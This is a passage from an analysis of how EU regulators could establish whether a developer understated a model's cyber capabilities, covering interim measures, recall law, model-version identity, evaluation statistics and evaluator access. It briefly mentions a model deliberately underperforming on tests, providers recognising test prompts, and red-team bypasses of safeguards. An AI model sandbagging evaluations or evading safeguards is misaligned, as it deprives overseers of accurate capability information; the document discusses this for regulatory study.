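The Commission can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation requires a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, and urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers.

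A re-test could help show urgency, for example if the evaluator had reached 54% on the released version with its safeguards on. It would be weaker evidence of an infringement, so the Commission would probably have to add something from the developer's records, such as the single attempts on the version with safeguards. Interim measures fit the corrective view less well than Article 93 does, because they require the Commission to take a provisional position on whether the developer broke the law, though it does not have to show intent or negligence at that stage.

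A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention such measures, and the Commission created the power in a regulation meant to set out detailed procedures. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it seek restrictions on a model, and that Article 5(3) only specifies how it does so in an emergency. The objection looks serious, because Article 93 provides for a request, which is weaker than an order.

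### Recall without fault in US car safety law

US car safety law separates correction from blame. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation may find, through testing or other means, that a vehicle has a safety defect. If the Secretary confirms the finding after hearing the manufacturer, the manufacturer must notify owners and remedy the defect. Another section of the Code requires the manufacturer to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation, and bars dealers from delivering affected new vehicles until they are fixed. Neither section requires the manufacturer to have been careless. NHTSA did not use the safety-defect ground for recall against Chrysler.

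The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) sets out what the government must prove to show that a vehicle has a defect. General Motors (GM) had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. The government submitted statements from 160 owners about 436 failures, and GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks. The court held that for a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without showing their cause. Failures from foreseeable abuse by owners counted, but GM could defend itself by proving the abuse was unforeseeable. The court sent the case back because the evidence on that point was still in dispute.

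In the later case *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that a "significant" number need only be more than trivial. Such a number creates a presumption of a defect, which the manufacturer can rebut.

An AI law could similarly treat a dangerous capability without matching safeguards as the defect. The evaluator's score would count if the evaluator used means that attackers could be expected to use, and the developer could rebut the presumption by showing that no attacker was likely to have them. The comparison is imperfect because a wheel that breaks is no use to anyone, while a model that can break into a network can also help defenders find the network's weak points, and restricting the model would take that help away.

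The GM case was slow even though it left out the question of fault. The investigation began in 1968, the agency ordered GM to notify owners in 1970, and the dispute was still in court in 1975. But a settlement protected some owners much earlier. In 1969, GM offered to replace the wheels on trucks with campers or other special bodies "as a matter of customer relations", without admitting a defect. The agency accepted but reserved the right to act further, much as the Commission can reopen a case after accepting commitments.

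### How AISI and CAISI help developers fix problems

AISI and CAISI cannot order a recall. They report problems to developers, who decide what to change. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI tested the released version of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the user's session. It first thought nobody could exploit them, but then found a way that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, without anyone having to decide whether it should have found them itself.

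From May to August 2025, AISI repeatedly tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, before and after product releases. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing its products, changing its enforcement and training its filters further. AISI had versions of the models without safeguards, details of the safeguards' design and accounts that OpenAI would not ban. Real attackers would have had none of these, so a successful bypass was a good reason to strengthen the safeguards but poor evidence that OpenAI had been careless.

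The institutes also report incidents in their own tests. OpenAI says that in July 2026, AISI detected unusual data transfers while evaluating OpenAI's models, stopped the related tests and shared the details with the company.

These accounts come from a developer with an interest in making the partnership look successful. They also concern flaws in software and safeguards, which are easier to correct than a dangerous ability. The developer in the example could not remove the model's skill at cyberattacks in a day. It would have to restrict access or add filters, which would somewhat inconvenience its customers, and neither institute could force it to do so.

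### The effect on developers' testing

Critics object that developers who face no penalty have less reason to test thoroughly. If the developer in the example had found the 54% before release, it would have had to delay the model while it built safeguards. Because it tested poorly, it could sell the model for eight months first. If it then only has to add the safeguards it should have had from the start, it has profited from testing poorly.

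Supporters of correction reply that delay, recall and bad publicity also cost developers money. The suspension of Fable 5 is an example, although it concerned bypassed safeguards rather than a higher capability score. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals at once but could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

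Fable 5 returned 19 days later with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The new filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, so some of the disruption continued after the model returned.

The case also shows that a suspension can harm a developer that tested extensively. Anthropic said at the time that it, government bodies and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. If that is right, the suspension added little safety. The threat of suspension encourages better testing only if better testing makes suspension less likely.

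Corrections also give developers little reason to test properly if re-tests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper test would delay a release at a cost of €30 million, while a poor test would lead to a withdrawal costing €60 million if a regulator re-tested the model. If the chance of a re-test is one in four, the expected cost of testing poorly is only €15 million. Testing properly becomes cheaper only if that chance rises above one in two, or if it stays at one in four and the developer also risks a fine of more than €60 million. The fine requires intent or negligence, so a careful developer whose model later scored higher would not have to pay it.

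Under EU rules, the Commission may request corrective measures under Article 93 before it opens proceedings for a fine, so it can have the safeguards strengthened within weeks and take longer to examine the developer's records. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, which should make re-tests more likely. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that it has requested any such measures.

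## Whether the model tested later is the same model

If the developer in the example updated its model between the two tests, both scores may be correct. An unchanged product name does not show that the model is the same, because a developer can change almost everything about a model without renaming it.

### What can change behind an unchanged name

A customer who sends an API request gets an answer from a whole service, and the model's weights are only one part of that service. The examples and effects in this table are illustrative.

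| Part of the service | Example of a change | Likely effect on a cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further on programming | Up, if the training works |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text | A new instruction to answer briefly | Down, if the model stops reasoning step by step |
| Filters | A new filter blocks attack code | Down |
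| Numerical precision | The server stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 (quantization) | Slightly down |
| Routing | The service sends some requests to a smaller model | Down |
| Serving software and hardware | New code for choosing the next token | None, unless the code is faulty |

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds distillation to the list. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another and can then serve the imitation.

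Further training is the most plausible of these explanations for the 17 extra tasks, though removing a filter could also raise a score. Most of the other changes would lower the re-test score and make the gap look smaller than it is. They could explain a higher re-test score only if they had affected the developer's test.

Many developers offer a dated snapshot, which should stay the same, alongside a general name that always points to the newest version. An evaluator who used the general name in the eighth month would have tested whatever version was newest that day. A snapshot is safer, but the evaluator still relies on the developer not to change it. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), outsiders rarely monitor such services for changes, because the fixed version name implies there will be none.

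### Documented changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changing models, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Each version had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Someone who re-tested GPT-3.5 in June with the same questions and prompt would have got a much higher score than in March, even if the March test had been faultless.

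Critics objected that some of the changes Chen and colleagues measured were in format, not ability, and details in the study support this objection. In June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a set that is half primes, regardless of the model's ability to identify them. It did not follow the instruction to think step by step, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version had scored only 59.6%. The coding test counted only programs that ran exactly as the model wrote them, so a correct program failed if it had stray formatting around it. A different prompt or more lenient grading might have recovered part of the loss.

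Serving faults can change a model's answers without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, to servers meant for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third, a compiler fault, could remove the most probable next token from the model's options, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

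How much customers noticed depended on where they bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other faults did not reach either platform. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a long cyber attempt could have run almost entirely on that server. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems customers use.

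If a developer ran its pre-release test on faulty servers, the model could score too low even though its weights never changed. The developer would then have to explain why it did not notice the fault, since the Code of Practice expects test teams to look for software bugs.

### How to compare a model's answers from two dates

An outsider can look for changes by comparing answers a service gave at different times. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that needs no access to the weights.

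1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked the model to continue them.
2. On the first date, the tester collects about ten answers to each prompt. One is not enough, because even an unchanged model varies its answers.
3. On the second date, the tester does the same with identical settings.
4. The tester takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character or token.
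5. The tester calculates a distance. It is the average count for pairs from the first date, plus the average for pairs from the second, minus twice the average for pairs with one answer from each date.
6. The tester shuffles the answers randomly between the dates, recalculates the distance and repeats this many times. If the shuffled answers rarely produce a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

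Suppose, with invented figures, that two answers from the same date agree at 14 positions on average, and two answers from different dates agree at 9. The distance is 14 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 10. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of 10 or more, a tester who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the service has changed.

In trials with known changes, such as lower precision, the method's median detection rate was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then spent less than $1 per check to test 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

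Some newer methods are more sensitive but need more from the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the token probabilities that some services return with their answers. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning by sending one token and requesting one back. *DiFR* (2025) relies on a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the seed fixed, an unchanged model should produce nearly the same text again, so a change is much less likely to go unnoticed.

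### What such comparisons can miss

These methods need data from the earlier version for comparison, and an evaluator who arrives after that version is withdrawn cannot collect new answers from it. The developer's records might supply the data instead. Under the Code, the developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. But the developer in the example made only one attempt per task, so the method of Gao and colleagues, which needs pairs of answers to the same task from the first date, would not work.

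*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) suggests a way around this. The tester collects one answer to each prompt from the suspect service and checks how typical it is of a reference model that the tester can run directly. An evaluator with internal access to the current version could perhaps use it as the reference and check the developer's old answers against it. Nobody seems to have tried this on long cyber transcripts, which also contain tool output.

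A comparison that finds no difference does not prove that the model is the same. Gao and colleagues' method was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, and the distance it measures can be zero for two different models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this method detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The same study measured large distances between copies of one model, even at a reputable provider, so false alarms are also possible.

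Providers can also make a comparison misleading, intentionally or not. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers alter a model's output through undocumented settings and default system prompts, while a dishonest one may send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and use the original model only for those.

Even a real change to the model may explain little of the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on coding tasks (R² = 0.39). A single step of fine-tuning is detectable, but it is unlikely to enable a model to solve 17 more cyber tasks.

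The evaluator can test the developer's defence more directly with a matched run, which repeats the developer's test at the recorded settings. If the current version again solves about 10 of the 50 tasks, updates are a poor explanation for the 54%, even if the weights have changed. If it solves 25, updates may explain most of the gap.

### Which version the legal duty covered

The EU's rules use "model" more broadly than an engineer comparing two test results would. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original developer builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, including versions fine-tuned after release. An update counts as a new model only if another company makes it and uses more than a third of the original training computation. The guidelines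 do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

On this reading, the developer's duties still apply to the model after every update. This may also help developers of older models. If their own updates never create a new model, a model released before August 2025 would keep its transition period until August 2027 however often they update it.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission publishes, also generally uses "model" in risk assessment to mean all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. The developer in the example could therefore hardly argue that it had no duty to consider its unguarded version because that was a different model.

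Two versions can legally count as the same model and still differ in ability. Suppose the developer tested and released its model in January, trained it further on programming in May, and kept the name. In September, the evaluator tests the May version, which scores 54%. That score is direct evidence only about the May version, but an accusation about the January test needs evidence about the January version.

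The developer may still have broken a duty in May. Under the Code, further training that materially changes a model's capabilities is one ground for updating its risk report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before the changed version reaches the market. A developer with an excellent January test could therefore breach this duty by releasing the May version before finishing a new assessment.

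Small updates are harder to judge. Each might be too minor to require a full assessment, but ten together could add a lot of ability. The Code partly covers this by requiring lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points the developer defines, for example by time or training computation. A serving fault is not a deliberate change, so the developer would have a reasonable time after discovering it to update its report.

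The developer may also have tested a different version from the one it released, if it kept training the model in the final weeks before release. The Code requires the report to describe the versions on the market and compare evaluation scores across versions, so the AI Office could check the report before running any test.

### Records that would settle the question

Good records would settle most disputes about identity without statistical detective work.

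| Record | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Archived weights | How the old version performs under any settings | Whether the filters, system prompt and serving software were the same |
| Cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does | Whether two sets of weights are identical | Whether the service was using those weights |
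| Serving logs | Which version and settings handled each request | Whether the logs are accurate and complete |

A developer could give the AI Office a hash of the model file at release without revealing anything about the weights. If the developer later supplied the January version for a re-test, the office could recalculate the hash and confirm that it had received the right file.

Neither the Code nor the European Commission's implementing regulation requires developers to archive old weights or serving logs. The Code's ten-year retention rule covers documentation, such as descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards. Developers must keep records about serious incidents for at least five years. They must protect their weights from theft until they publish them or the weights are "securely deleted", so the Code evidently allows deletion.

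The Code comes closest to requiring a hash in its *Model Documentation Form*, which calls for evidence of a model's authenticity "where available". The suggested evidence is a secure hash for models that developers distribute as files, and the web address for models that customers use as a service. The web address can stay the same while the weights behind it change.

The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, and nobody can repeat a test on a deleted model, so the Commission might argue with some force that the Code implies a duty to archive models. But the Code's examples of how to show reproducibility include test data, code, computing environments and elicitation techniques, but not old weights. A court might hesitate to fine a developer for failing to keep something the Code does not expressly require it to keep.

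This is a serious gap, since the Commission has at least five years to impose a fine and a developer could delete the tested version after one year. The Commission has to prove the breach, so deletion would protect a careless developer. It would also deprive a careful developer of the best evidence that its model scored 20%.

A duty to retain model versions would add little to storage costs, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The risk of theft is a stronger objection, because it grows with every copy. Lawmakers could limit that risk by applying the duty only to versions whose tests supported a release decision, and by letting developers keep those versions encrypted and offline.

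Until such a duty exists, the Commission could ask for a list of versions, with their dates and hashes, in its first request for information. It would also need its own record of the version it tests, especially if it has the developer switch off logging during the evaluation.

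## Whether chance explains the difference

Even if the evaluator tests the same version the developer released, at the same settings, the two scores will rarely match. The developer in the example could therefore argue that its 20% was bad luck. Whether that is plausible depends on how much the model's results vary from run to run, and on how many tasks and attempts each side used.

### Why the same model gives different answers

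A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

In practice, a model often doesn't give the same output each time it receives the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the problem mainly to the way servers group requests. The grouping can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, the order can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost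 in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up long sums differently for large and small batches, so other people's requests can change the last digits of the probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the software picks.

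The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

To fix this, the company rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new calculations were slower. A smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 short requests, or 42 seconds after some optimisation. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, have since adopted the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

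Hardware can also affect a model's score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of batch size, chip type and number of chips. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a small set of competition maths problems and about 1 point on a larger set of maths problems. Calculating with 32 bits per number instead of 16 removed almost all of the variation.

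Yuan and colleagues attribute variation in a model's answers partly to parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation because the same multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row when the batch stayed the same. Both found that batch size changes a model's answers, so their disagreement hardly matters in a dispute about scores. An evaluator that runs the developer's weights on its own computers cannot expect to get the developer's exact answers, even at temperature zero.

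### How small differences grow in long tasks

In a long task, each token depends on everything before it, including the output of earlier commands, so a trivial difference near the start can change the result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on 500 programming tasks. They ran each task ten times with every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

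In one task, the model had to add a method to part of Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more widely and succeeded. This one example doesn't prove that the different wording caused the failure, but it shows that two runs of an unchanged model can end in opposite results.

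The best and worst of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and settings. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points on a test of 500 programming tasks. If cyber tasks vary as much as these do, the standard deviation on a test of 50 tasks would be about three times as large, or nearly 5 points, and a difference of two or three solved tasks would be normal.

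Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. It lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with the same scaffold, while another model scored about the same at both settings. A developer that chose temperature zero to make its test repeatable could therefore have unintentionally understated its model's capabilities.

A model's score on a single task can vary far more between runs than its average over many tasks. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of models that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. Some of the variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors, timeouts and retry rules among the causes. A developer that tested on an overloaded server could have lost tasks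 to timeouts, and averaging over more runs would not remove this testing fault if it affected every run.

### How large a gap chance can produce

The standard error of a score measures how far the score is likely to be from the rate the tester would get with an unlimited number of similar tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that solves a share p of n independent tasks. The developer's score of 10 out of 50 has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 5.7 percentage points, and the evaluator's score of 27 out of 50 has a standard error of about 7.0 points.

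To get the standard error of the gap between two separate scores, the tester squares each score's standard error, adds the squares and takes the square root. In the example, this is √(5.7² + 7.0²), or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the measured gap. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 such comparisons.

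Suppose the evaluator also does a matched run, using the developer's recorded settings, and the model solves 12 tasks. This allows three comparisons.

| Comparison | Tasks solved, of 50 | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test and re-test | 10 and 27 | 34 points | 9 | 16 to 52 |
| Developer's test and matched run | 10 and 12 | 4 points | 8 | −12 to 20 |
| Matched run and re-test | 12 and 27 | 30 points | 9 | 12 to 48 |

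The 34-point gap is almost four times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons, so the developer cannot plausibly attribute all of it to chance. The calculation tests only for chance, so it does not show that the developer is responsible for the gap.

The 4-point difference between the developer's test and the matched run is well within what chance produces, so it is not evidence that the developer misreported its score or that the model improved. It does not prove that the model stayed the same either, because the interval includes a real improvement of up to 20 points. Comparing the matched run with the full re-test is more useful. The evaluator got 12 and 27 from the same version of the model, apart from its safeguards, so the changed test conditions probably account for most of the difference.

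The developer can also use these formulas to defend its release decision. If the model's true success rate at the developer's settings had been 40%, the threshold, it would have solved 10 or fewer of the 50 tasks only about 0.2% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that the model was over the threshold at those settings and scored this low by chance. If the model had solved 16 tasks, its score of 32% would still have been below the threshold, but the 95% interval would have reached 45%, and a careful developer would have run more attempts before relying on the score.

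A tester can calculate in advance the smallest gap a test is likely to detect. With 50 single attempts on each side, a model whose true success rate rose from 20% to 45% would produce a statistically significant gap about 80% of the time. The test would miss smaller improvements more often. Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points requires about 1,000 questions under fairly favourable assumptions. Few developers could write that many realistic cyberattack tasks.

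### A real comparison with few attempts

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show how little one can conclude from a small number of attempts. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

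The success rate doubled, but chance could easily explain the gap. With such small numbers, the usual method is Fisher's exact test:

1. Put the results of all 20 attempts together, which gives 9 successes and 11 failures.
2. Assume that the version made no difference, so any 9 of the 20 attempts could have been the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to choose them.
3. Count the ways that split the successes between the two versions at least as unequally as 3 and 6, in either direction. There are 62,120.
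4. Divide the second number by the first. The result, called the p-value, is about 0.37.

Two equally capable versions would therefore differ by this much or more in about 37% of such comparisons, given 9 successes in all. That is far above the 5% that researchers commonly use as a limit, so these 20 attempts do not show whether the versions are equally capable. The newer version would have needed 9 successes out of 10 for the figure to fall below 5%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed at least 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of showing the difference.

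AISI had other evidence besides this comparison when it called the newer version stronger. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. But if a developer reported 3 successes in 10 attempts on a single simulation and a regulator got 6 in 10, the regulator would have very weak evidence that the developer's figure was wrong.

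More detailed scoring helps when attempts are expensive. Pass/fail scoring treats an attempt that fails at step 3 the same as one that fails at step 31, although the second came much closer. AISI therefore also counts completed steps. The earlier version averaged 22 of 32 steps, and AISI's graph shows the range between its best and worst runs at each token budget.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

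The standard errors in the example combine two kinds of variation. Another set of 50 tasks might have been easier or harder, and another run on the same 50 tasks would have given somewhat different results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Repeating the test on the same tasks reduces only the prediction noise.

In a worked example, Miller assumes that the model's chance of success is spread evenly over the tasks, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the average score is then (1/12 + 1/(6K))/n for n tasks with K attempts at each. The 1/12 comes from differences between tasks, and the 1/(6K) from differences between attempts at the same task. For 50 tasks, this gives the following standard errors in percentage points.

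| Attempts per task, averaged | For similar tasks in general | For these 50 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.1 | 0 |

Which column applies depends on the accusation. If the question is whether the developer's reported score was right for its 50 tasks, only the variation between runs matters, and repeated runs can settle it. But no number of repeats can make up for having only 50 tasks if the question is how good the model is at cyberattacks in general. AISI accounts for variation between both runs and tasks when it estimates time horizons. It randomly resamples the tasks in its own results, and the runs within those tasks, 1,000 times and reports how much the estimate varies. It also warns that its longest estimates depend on six tasks of eight hours or more.

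The formulas also treat the tasks as independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 50 tasks are ten security flaws in five versions each, and a model that can exploit a flaw solves all five versions. The test then provides only ten independent measurements of the model's general ability. The standard error of the 34-point gap would rise from 9 to about 20, and chance would become a possible explanation again. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. This objection is much weaker if the dispute is only about the score on these same 50 tasks.

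### Comparing results task by task

The developer and the evaluator used the same tasks, so they can compare results task by task, in a paired comparison. This removes much of the variation between tasks, because a task that is hard in one test is usually hard in the other.

Suppose 8 tasks were solved in both the developer's test and the matched run, 2 only in the developer's test and 4 only in the matched run. The gap is still 4 points, but its standard error falls from 8 points to about 5. If chance alone decided the 6 tasks with different results, each would be equally likely to favour either test, and a split at least as unequal as 4 to 2 would occur 69% of the time.

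Now suppose that the model solved 9 tasks in both the developer's test and the full re-test, 1 only in the developer's test and 18 only in the re-test. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 1 about once in 13,000 comparisons. Miller recommends comparing results task by task in this way wherever practical, because it makes a test more precise without more runs. The AI Office would need the developer's result on every task for this, so it should ask for those results as well as the total score.

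The regulator should also ask how many times the developer ran the test. If the standard deviation is nearly 5 points, a developer that ran it five times and reported only the lowest score would, on average, understate the model's typical result by 5 or 6 points. The regulator can exaggerate the difference if it re-tests 20 abilities and publishes only the largest gap, because at least one gap will probably look significant at the 5% level even if every gap is due to chance. Both can avoid suspicion of selective reporting by reporting every run.

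### What counts as a consistent result

The Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible. The glossary in the European Commission's text defines this as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Consistent results do not have to be identical, so the developer's 10 tasks and the matched run's 12 are consistent, even if no two transcripts agree beyond the first few tokens.

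Identical outputs would not make a test reliable. With the method from Thinking Machines Lab and the same hardware and settings, the developer might get exactly 10 solved tasks every time it ran its test at temperature zero. But a small change to the prompt could change the model's output on many tasks, so the developer would still not know whether 10 was typical. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Doing so might turn a task the model would solve 60% of the time into one it always solves, and a task it would solve 40% of the time into one it never solves. The variation would then be between tasks instead of between runs, and repeating the test could not reduce it.

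A distribution of scores from several independent runs would be better evidence for the developer. If the model had solved between 7 and 13 of the 50 tasks in each of ten runs, a matched run with 12 solved would support the developer's account, and one with 25 would count heavily against it. Four runs on each side would usually be enough to detect a gap of 10 points on these tasks, again assuming a standard deviation of nearly 5. Each side would need 200 attempts, which a company that trains advanced models can afford.

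The Code also requires "internal validity", meaning that results are as accurate as scientifically possible and free of flaws that could undermine them. Its examples of how to show this include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated runs under different conditions, but a developer could use other methods. Still, a developer that made one attempt at each of 50 tasks and reported no margin of error would have difficulty showing that it had met the requirement.

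If the developer claimed that its model could not complete an attack, one success is enough to disprove the claim, provided the transcript shows that the model really carried out the attack. Failures are much weaker evidence for the claim, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single success does not show how often the model would succeed again. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 52.9% of its tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. If the developer's threshold is a success rate, such as the 40% in the example, the evaluator has to measure that rate over many attempts.

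## How access, tools and scoring rules change the result

Even if the evaluator in the example has tested the right version of the model enough times to rule out chance, the score still depends on how much of the model the evaluator can access, which software it connects to the model, and what it counts as a success. Each of these can make the re-test score higher or lower than the developer's.

### What each level of access allows

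Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels for outside evaluators. They designed the levels with the EU's Code of Practice in mind, mostly for tests before release, but the levels are just as useful for describing a re-test. An ordinary customer's API access falls below the lowest level.

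| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Prompts and answers, with safeguards on | Whatever the developer publishes | While the model is on sale |
| AL1 | Saved versions from training, an unguarded version, the model's full reasoning text, filters on or off | Brief assertions, for example about conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
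| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, the filters' responses | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to internal states, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

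With a public API, a tester can write prompts, connect a scaffold and count successes. Charnock and colleagues warn that, with only this access, safeguards can hide what the model can do and rate limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result. The reasoning text available at AL1 helps with the safeguards problem because it can show whether the model failed to find the flaw or decided not to help.

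Some measurements take far fewer attempts when the tester can see token probabilities. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, a tester who sees only its answers needs about 100 attempts to estimate that rate to within 9 percentage points. With token probabilities, the tester can read the rate from a single reply, as long as the answer is one token long. This helps less in a long cyberattack, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on the output of each command.

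Charnock and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities. At AL3, the tester can also read and change the model's internal states while the model runs. The tester can use gradients, which show how a small change in each internal number would affect the output, to search for hidden abilities systematically instead of guessing at prompts. These methods may also expose a model that performs badly on purpose. But the evidence for them comes from models with published weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a closed model.

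The Code provides for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to methods that go beyond it, though they acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently. If they are right, a high score that depends on AL3 methods is weak evidence that a developer fell short of the state of the art. The Commission could reply that the levels describe outsiders' access, and that the developer's own staff had the weights from the beginning.

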